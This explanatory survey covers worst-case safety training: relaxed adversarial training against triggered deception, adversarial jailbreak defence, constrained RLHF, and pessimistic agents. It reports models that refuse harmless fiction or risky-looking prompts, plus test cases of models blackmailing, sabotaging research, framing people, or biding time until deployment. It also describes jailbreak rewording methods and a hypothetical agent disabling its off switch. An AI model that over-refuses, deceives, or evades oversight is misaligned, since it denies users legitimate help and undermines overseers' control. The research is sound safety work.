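Any search that has to produce the triggering input will miss some failures. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. An adversary cannot write down the factors during training, but somebody might publish them years later.

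*Relaxed adversarial training*, which Christiano proposed and Evan Hubinger developed further in 2019, asks the adversary only to describe such a situation. In Hubinger's version, a strengthened copy of the model acts as the adversary and estimates two probabilities. Training then penalises the model by their product:

P(the situation arises in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it arises).

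If there is a 1% chance that the factors appear and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.9%, even though nobody has produced the input. If the estimates are right, 0.9% is a lower bound on the model's overall probability of misbehaving, because other situations may also trigger failures. Relaxing the search makes it more powerful but still doesn't show that it has found every such situation.

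The second probability is harder to estimate because the overseer cannot run the model on the factors and has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. One reader of Hubinger's proposal objected that training against this check could teach a model to look safe without being safe. Hubinger replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. He hoped to use it early in training to enforce a simple property that rules out deception.

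Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection to Christiano's programme. Adversarial training has to find every way a system could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough for a catastrophe. Shah accepted that an adversary with enough information about the model might succeed, but thought it would be very hard to know that it had succeeded. He also expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments.

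Christiano replied that this depends on the requirement. If avoiding harm is easy and the task is hard, checking for harm might add little to the resources needed for training. He also argued that gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. Inspecting the model's activity on ordinary data might therefore reveal a malign tendency even if nobody has found its trigger. Both replies give reasons for hope but no method. Shah doubted that people could understand every failure such an inspection might uncover. If they couldn't, a clean inspection would prove no more than a failed search for the trigger.

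### The injury experiment

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a task where failures could take almost any form. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. It had to avoid introducing any new physical injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. The team trained a classifier to detect injuries, without retraining the language model, and the system kept drawing sentences until one passed the classifier.

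The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The team then ran three rounds of attacks, retraining on the failures after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the successful passages. This added 12,514 examples, some of them harmless.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score. This added 4,904 examples.

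To make the comparison fair, the team removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time.

The finished system rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.18%. This strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts but hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could draw another sentence. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones in 49.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. A system that cannot try again would lose more quality at the same threshold.

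Adversarial training doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary text, where the classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious excerpts before the training and two afterwards. The test was too small to detect an improvement at this level, because even a classifier that missed none could only have been shown to have a miss rate below about 0.12%, at 95% confidence.

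In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for much higher reliability. He connected the two measurements to two ways a deceptive system might fail. It could wait for a clear sign that it was in deployment, which the attacks imitate. It could also misbehave at random, but so rarely that training would probably miss it and only a very large test on ordinary inputs could detect it. Filan suggested a third way, in which the system steers the world into an unfamiliar state and fails there. Ziegler replied that the overseer should count the steering itself as a failure.

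The team later found a more serious problem, which was that the classifier could miss obvious injuries. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implied. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The experiment shows that adversarial training can double the search time and still leave a classifier that misses an obvious catastrophe. It does not show that adversarial training must fail, because the team also thought that they had retrained too seldom and used too small a model.

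### Adversarial training for language models

Recent methods protect language models much better, though still far from completely. Safety training normally teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons defences fail. The search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may leave out ordinary ways of wording a request. Earlier work concentrated on improving the search, and some of the resulting models resisted elaborate attacks but failed against simple rewordings.

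Hu and colleagues address both problems. They use a second language model to generate 1,000 varied prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful response, and keep the 16 that work best against the model they want to protect. During training, they also search for the worst change to the lists of numbers that represent each prompt inside the model. These numbers can vary continuously, so gradient search takes much less computation than trying different words.

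They tested the models with five kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests. In the table, an attack on a request counts as successful if any of the five kinds worked. Compliance is the share of prompts answered in a test made up of safe prompts that look risky.

| Training | Llama3-8B: attack success | Llama3-8B: compliance | Qwen2.5-14B: attack success | Qwen2.5-14B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
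| Original model | 100% | 66% | 100% | 75% |
| Search over internal numbers only | 88% | 46% | 93% | 54% |
| Search over numbers and text | 77% | 46% | 75% | 39% |
| Varied prompts and search over numbers | 36% | 46% | 18% | 46% |

Both parts of the method are necessary. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the varied prompts without the search, at least one attack still succeeded for 88% of requests. Using 16 varied prompts per harmful response instead of 1 cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%. They also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is close to that on real prompts if the generator imitates real prompts well enough. However, attackers don't have to choose prompts the way ordinary users do. The 18% is also a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, since it covers only five attacks.

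Another approach is to train the attacker as well. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues train one language model to reword harmful requests and another to refuse them. The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed answer and one for that answer serving the original harmful purpose. A rewording that scores 0.9 for detail and 0.1 for purpose earns 0.09. Averaging the scores would give it 0.5, so the attacker could do well by asking for something harmless.

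After one cycle, the average harmfulness score across five unfamiliar kinds of attack fell by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% when Markasserithodi and colleagues instead trained the defender on examples of a single existing attack. After three cycles, the reduction reached 76%. The defence was weaker against an attacker that saw each refusal and tried again, with one cycle reducing harmfulness by only 20–28%. Under one other kind of attack, harmfulness rose on one of the two test sets, though from a very low level.

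*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also supports including a search. It trains a model on simulated internal states that resemble those produced by successful attacks. Without the adversarial step, the simulated states covered fewer of the real ones, and safety improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower point.

### The cost in refusals and computation

Adversarial training can make a model less helpful while leaving its general knowledge almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues' full method changed scores on a broad test of academic knowledge by less than two percentage points, but it reduced compliance with safe prompts that looked risky by 20 to 28 points. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts that looked risky. Most of the risky-looking prompts it refused involved fiction, role play or figurative language. Its score on a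 test of conversation quality also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, mainly because it got worse at reasoning.

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals of fictional requests on the grounds that many attacks use fictional framings. Such refusals may be reasonable for a system that controls dangerous equipment, but they make a writing assistant less useful. Refusing more often also does not guarantee safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between unnecessary refusals and harmful compliance across 21 models. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

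Attack and defence also both require computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. One attack needed 20 times as much against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion, and another needed 2.8 times as much. The final success rates were similar, so the larger model slowed these attacks but did not stop them. Later training can also undo earlier gains in robustness. After a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one attack succeeded 90% of the time and needed far less computation than before.

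*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared the computation that attackers and defenders need on several text classification tasks. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training, but more computation for the same improvement. For every model studied, when the defender increased computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate with a proportionally smaller increase. For instance, if the computation needed for a successful attack grew with the square root of the defender's, a hundredfold increase in adversarial training would require only a tenfold increase from the attacker. The trend across model sizes suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. Until then, adversarial training is most useful against attackers with limited computation, since a determined attacker often has enough to keep searching.

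## Safety constraints in language model training

Adversarial training changes the inputs a model trains on, but developers can also change the training objective by adding a limit on harm. Many language models are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If a single reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer can score well despite being harmful.

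### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for each, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R(x, y), where x is a prompt and y is an answer. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model* C(x, y), meant to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

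The researchers started from this problem:

maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the model may give.

This is the basic robust problem from the first section. The prompt, together with the chance events that determine which answer the model samples, plays the role of the environment. But reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues replaced the constraint with a limit on the average:

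average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0,

where d is an adjustable margin. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, make the same substitution and list several other methods that do. The original constraint may even be impossible to satisfy if we take it literally. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, and some of those texts are harmful.

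Safe RLHF enforces the average limit with the Lagrangian method, which trains the model to maximise the average of R − λC and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. There is only one distribution of prompts, so the conflict between worst cases that can make this method fail under uncertain dynamics doesn't arise. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

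Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, they attacked the model to find new training prompts. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model also became more helpful. Based on its ratings, people would be expected to prefer its answers to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

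Developers can also apply an average limit without retraining the model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, choose λ using a small set of prompts. For each new prompt, the unchanged model can then write several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5, the first answer scores higher, at 4 against 3.5. With λ = 1, the second scores higher, at 4 against 3. The right λ depends on the prompts, so the average cost may exceed the limit if users' prompts differ from those used to choose λ.

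### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts and each answer receives a harm score. Ninety-nine answers are harmless and score −1 each, and one is severely harmful and scores 90. The average is −0.09, so the model satisfies a limit of zero on the average score. If the 99 harmless answers were more cautious and scored −2 each, the harmful answer could score up to 198 and the model would still satisfy the limit.

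Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already satisfied the constraint.

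Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a harmless answer counts as zero and cannot offset a harmful one. In the example, the average becomes 0.9 and the model breaks the limit. Because none of the new costs are negative, their average can be zero only if the model has no chance of giving an answer with a positive cost. RePO therefore aims to satisfy the original constraint, which covers every prompt in the data and every answer the model may give.

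RePO does not guarantee that the trained model satisfies the safety constraint. It subtracts λ × max(C, 0) from the reward and raises λ while violations continue, up to a cap. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost C of 0.2 and its reward is 2 higher than that of the best harmless answer. With λ = 5 the penalty is only 1, so training still favours the harmful answer. The penalty exceeds the difference in reward only when λ is above 10. Training also uses batches of sampled prompts and answers, which may never include a rare harmful answer.

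Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which both use an average limit. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified as safe.

| Training | Alpaca-7B: cost model | Alpaca-7B: GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B: cost model | Llama3.2-3B: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
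| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF reduced the average cost to −12.5, far below the limit of zero, yet 9.4% of its answers still had a positive cost. RePO reduced this share to 3.9%, so it did not make the model safe on every prompt either. GPT-4 rated many more answers unsafe than the cost model did. The GPT-4 evaluation used partly different prompts, so errors in the cost model may not explain the whole difference. But RePO was trained with the same cost model, so the cost model's evaluation of it is lenient.

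### HC-RLHF

Safe RLHF does not establish that a trained model meets even the average limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which has two stages. During training, the constraint is deliberately pessimistic:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

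where τ is the limit and K depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence. The finished model then answers m prompts that played no part in training. It passes if

average cost + t × (standard deviation of cost)/√m ≤ τ,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is zero, and the model's answers to the test prompts have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 test prompts, the left-hand side is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the model passes. With 400, it is −0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14, and the same model fails because there is too little evidence.

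The algorithm is guaranteed to have at most a probability δ, here 10%, of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit. This probability is over the random choice of data. The guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts, even with more data. The model with 99 harmless answers for every severely harmful one has an average cost of −0.09 and a standard deviation of about 9. If its answers to a test set of 17,000 prompts are in exactly those proportions, it passes despite giving 170 severely harmful answers.

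The guarantee also assumes that the average cost in the test is normally distributed. This is a reasonable approximation for large samples, but a poor one when severe harm is very rare. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a severe answer, a test with 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case neither the average nor the standard deviation reflects the danger. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the normal assumption if costs are bounded. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers have no reason to keep to that distribution.

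The first experiment ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 10%. It never returned a model that broke the limit. If the runs were independent, this would support a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. The second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF by training Llama3.2-3B once with each method at each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

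"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. Chittepu and colleagues let the developer decide what to do next, and suggest returning to the base model as one option, though that model may be more harmful than the one that failed the test.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. If J is the average cost minus the limit, the model trains to maximise

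average reward − λ × max(J, 0).

Certifiable Safe RLHF is similar to RePO, except that it averages the costs before removing negative values, while RePO removes them first. For the 100 answers in the example, J is −0.09 and the penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle, because it would depend on the single worst violation.

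Their theorem bounds how far the best policy under this objective can exceed the average limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10. A policy that exceeds the limit by v incurs a penalty of λv, while the best policy within the limit incurs none and has a reward at most 10 lower. A policy that exceeds the limit can therefore be optimal only if λv is at most 10. With λ = 100, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. The published theorem gives the same λ for rewards between −10 and 10, but rewards can then differ by as much as 20, so λ must be twice as large to guarantee the same bound.

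The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. In practice, Pandit and colleagues also choose a moderate value of λ by experiment instead of calculating it from the range of rewards. "Certifiable" therefore refers to a bound on average cost under ideal optimisation, not to a certificate for the trained model.

They also change the cost model so that it learns directly from 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe and gives scores between 0 and 1. This restricts safety compensation, because no answer can have a negative cost. If the average score is at most 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or higher. However, an answer that could lead to a catastrophe also scores at most 1, no more than any other clearly unsafe answer.

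On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the new cost model rated 106 of the Certifiable Safe RLHF model's answers safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF model's. People who compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts preferred Certifiable Safe RLHF for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455, with 40 ties. This advantage is much smaller than the one measured with the cost model, though the human comparison included other prompts as well as jailbreaks, and people judged which answer was better, not whether each was safe.

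### RAD

An average hides rare, severe cases, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses the model before safety training as a reference and aims for *first-order stochastic dominance*, which here means that the trained model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost level. If 1% of the reference model's answers have a cost above 50, at most 1% of the trained model's answers may.

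Dominance compares the two models at every cost level, but not on every prompt. If the reference model gives a harmful answer to one prompt and the trained model gives an equally harmful answer to a different one, their cost distributions are the same. The standard is also relative, so a trained model can meet it and still be harmful if the reference model is harmful.

The constraint that RAD uses in training is weaker than dominance. Sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, and let Q(q) be the cost at position q, where q runs from 0 to 1. The constraint is

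average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ.

The constraint counts the positions where the new model has a lower cost than the reference and ignores those where its cost is higher. Suppose every answer from the reference costs 0, while nine in ten of the new model's answers cost −12 and the tenth costs 50. The improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. But the worst tenth of answers has become much more harmful, and the average cost is −5.8, which is too high to meet the limit of −10 used for Safe RLHF in the same experiments.

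The unweighted constraint is weaker than the average limit it replaces. Any model that lowers the average cost by κ also satisfies it, because ignoring the positions where cost rose can only make the total reduction larger. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that improvement is guaranteed only if the ignored increases vanish, and say that these increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

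RAD can also give some positions more weight than others. If all the weight is on the worst tenth of answers, the new model in the example shows no improvement and fails. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven different weightings, using prompts and human judgements from the BeaverTails dataset. The cost model rated 55% of answers safe before safety training and 93% after Safe RLHF. The RAD versions ranged from 88% to 97%. Five did better than Safe RLHF, and two did worse, including the one with equal weights. The best version put all its weight on the answers with the highest cost. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers were less harmful.

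The researchers also compared the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Five of the seven RAD versions won more comparisons against Safe RLHF than they lost. One of these five won 28%, lost 20% and tied the rest. The equal-weight version lost slightly more than it won.

### Worst-case errors in human feedback

The methods described so far assume that the feedback is correct. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses robust optimisation to guard against errors in it. For any prompt and pair of answers, a source of feedback gives a probability that the first answer is preferred. The uncertainty set contains every source whose probabilities differ from people's true preference probabilities by at most ρ, and the model trains to minimise its average loss under the worst source in the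 set.

The worst case has a simple formula. For each pair, define a score

s = β[ln(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. The score is positive if training has shifted the model towards the first answer. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) if people prefer the first answer and ln(1 + eˢ) if they prefer the second, and the difference between the two is exactly s. Shifting the probability p by ρ in the more harmful direction therefore adds ρ|s| to the expected loss, so that

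robust loss = ordinary loss + ρ × average of |s|.

For example, if s = 2, the two possible losses are 0.127 and 2.127. With p = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.327. If the feedback may be off by 5 percentage points, the worst case is p = 0.85, and the loss rises by 0.05 × 2 to 0.427.

The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point in response to unreliable feedback. This helps if the feedback is wrong, but it also slows the correction of a harmful starting model. The penalty can also shrink for a less desirable reason, which is that the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the two sampled answers seldom differ and the average of |s| is small.

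This method assumes the worst-case feedback error on every comparison, but it averages the loss over prompts and has no separate limit on harm. The theory assumes a simplified class of models with fixed features, and guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes bring little improvement. The main results are proofs, not tests on language models.

None of these methods guarantees safety on every prompt:

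| Method | What it limits or minimises | What the guarantee or aim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average learned cost | The average over prompts and answers |
| RePO | Learned cost of each answer, through a capped penalty | Every prompt and answer as an aim, not a guarantee |
| HC-RLHF | Average learned cost | The average, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average learned cost | The average, for the best possible policy |
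| RAD | Distribution of learned cost relative to a reference model | Every cost level as an aim, pooled over prompts |
| Oracle-robust alignment | Average loss on human preferences | Every feedback error of up to ρ |

### Errors in the cost model

Every harm limit in the table applies to learned cost, not to harm itself. If the cost model never underestimated an answer's true cost by more than e, a developer could guarantee a true cost below zero by keeping the learned cost below −e. But this bound would have to hold for every possible answer, and nobody has such a bound for a neural network.

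Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful. The human judgements were also uncertain, as crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was only 66.5%. Errors may matter more after training than these figures suggest, because training favours answers with a high reward and a low learned cost, including harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Peng and colleagues had to tune their method to avoid meaningless text that might score well with both the reward and cost models.

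Pandit and colleagues identify a problem with learning costs from comparisons. If annotators compare two harmless answers, the cost model has to score one as more harmful. Five answers to the same prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless answer's score above zero. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to individual words. For example, one answer said that picking a lock without a lockpick wasn't realistic and suggested calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model scored it 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while their own model scored it 0.05.

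Human experts checked both cost models on 1,000 answers from the Certifiable Safe RLHF model:

| Cost model | Answers rated safe | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The new cost model correctly classified far more of the safe answers, which should make the trained model more useful. But when it classified an answer as safe, it was wrong about as often as the old one. So a trained model could satisfy the learned limit on every answer and still give a harmful answer about 6% of the time.

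HC-RLHF and RAD train their cost models on comparisons alone, without safety labels. The comparison formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so a model that added 5 to the cost of every answer to a prompt would fit the data equally well. A cost of zero therefore need not mark the border between safe and harmful answers. A developer would have to find that border separately, for instance by checking labelled answers.

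Sound statistics do not correct errors in the cost model. Suppose the model underestimates the cost of 1% of answers by 20 each and is accurate on the rest. The true average cost is then 0.2 higher than the average the model predicts. HC-RLHF's 90% confidence allows for an unlucky sample of prompts but not for this difference, and testing more prompts with the same cost model would not reveal it. For RAD, errors that affect the reference and the trained model equally may cancel out, but training changes the answers and may change the errors too. Oracle-robust alignment allows for errors in the feedback, but a cost model trained on perfect feedback could still give the wrong cost for unfamiliar answers. A more robust approach would impose the limit under every cost model consistent with the data, but none of these methods does so.

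### Training on cases or on reasons

A harm limit in training can apply only to the situations that training covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic cannot list and train on every situation in which its Claude models might misbehave. They studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations.

The researchers' main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

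Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the visible misbehaviour and makes the underlying problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, almost never used blackmail in the tests. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, though those models also differed in other ways.

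A different dataset worked better. It contained conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice but took no action. With only 3 million tokens of this data, the model improved as much on the original tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did best in the separate audits. The quality of the advice was essential. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

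The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. These results suggest that explanations and principles can influence behaviour in situations the training data don't cover. But they come from particular tests, and a rate of 19%, or even 1%, is far from a guarantee that a model will behave well in every situation.

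### Withholding a model that fails

When training does not produce a safe enough model, the developer can decline to release it. For example, a company that requires its models never to deceive their testers could withhold a new model that deceives them in several tests.

A single failure shows that the model doesn't meet the standard, so the company can withhold it without a theory of every possible environment. Passing every test would not have proved the model safe in the worst case, because a proof would also have to cover untested situations.

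Withholding the model prevents the harm its release would have caused, even if no one can calculate how much, but it does not make any other model safer. Users would still have any models the company had already released, and the case for those models would depend on the tests run on them.

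## Caution over an unlimited set of world models

A developer can assign probabilities to the environments an AI system might meet even when there are too many to list. A *world model* describes one environment by giving the probability of each observation and reward, given everything the system has seen and done so far. Suppose the developer can number the world models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each one a positive prior probability. Because the probabilities add up to one, some finite group of models covers at least 99% of the total, and a larger finite group covers at least 99.9999%. The system can then be cautious about a finite group even though the whole class is infinite.

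In the first section, environment n did harm nx at autonomy level x, the harm limit was 1.2, and no positive level was safe in every environment. If environment n has probability 1/2ⁿ, the first seven environments cover just over 99% of the probability, and x = 0.17 meets the limit in all of them. The first 20 cover more than 99.9999%, but x must fall to 0.06. The company gets a usable answer by ignoring every environment outside the group. The result is therefore closer to a chance constraint than to a worst-case guarantee, and its probabilities are the designer's beliefs, not measured frequencies.

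Evidence changes which models belong to the group. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by the probability the model gave to that observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. The updated probabilities, called *posterior* probabilities, fall for models that predict badly.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that works this way. It ranks the world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy π that does best in the worst of the models it has kept:

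maximise over π the minimum over kept models ν of V(π, ν),

where V is the discounted return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Raising β adds models and makes the agent more pessimistic. The models can depend on the whole history, so the theory needs neither a finite list of states nor a guarantee that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

Suppose four theories about the world remain, and an AI system is considering one action.

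| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |

The products add up to the average probability of harm, 0.085. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps theories 1 and 2, which cover 0.90 of the total probability, and the worst-case probability of harm is 0.05. With β = 0.95, it also keeps theory 3, and the worst case rises to 0.60. It adds theory 4 only once β reaches 0.98.

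If the system rejects actions with an estimated harm probability above 0.10, it accepts this one at β = 0.85 and rejects it at β = 0.95. At β = 0.85, the pessimistic estimate is lower than the average. Taking the worst case can therefore be less cautious than averaging, because it ignores the discarded theories, while the average gives them some weight.

### Deferring to a mentor

A pessimistic agent avoids unfamiliar actions, so it might never discover good ones. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value of letting the mentor act in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its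 worst-case value is zero.

In the example, let value be one minus the probability of harm, and suppose no other action is better. With β = 0.95, Y is 0.40. If X is 0.95 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.55/2, or about 28%. With β = 0.99, the agent keeps theory 4, so Y is zero and the agent always defers.

The performance theorem assumes that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy both have positive prior probability, and that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Then, with probability one, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to an error that shrinks to zero, and the probability of deferring also goes to zero. The proof relies on all the kept models eventually predicting correctly the consequences of the actions the agent actually takes.

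The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails at every step by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The theorem doesn't limit how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that finite limits are impossible in general because an environment may contain traps, mistakes that nobody can undo. The theorem also compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already fallen into a trap, the mentor would do badly there too, so matching the mentor is no evidence that the agent has avoided disaster.

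### Respecting precedent

Safety requires a separate theorem about events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example the agent disabling its off switch. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. No observation made before E can distinguish μ from μ_E, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed until E happens. As long as the agent keeps μ_E in its set of models, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another policy, or defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

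Misleading observations could push μ_E out of the kept group. However, the probability that the true environment's posterior ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. It follows that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The class of models only has to contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by covering only events that a program can check within slightly tighter limits.

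The bound is useful only when β is extremely close to 1. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, β = 0.99 gives a bound of 10,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a high probability for μ. This helps, but it doesn't change the ratio of μ_E's probability to μ's. If describing E takes 20 extra bits and the prior halves with each bit, that ratio is about one in a million, so β must be just as high even after the agent has learned everything else about its environment.

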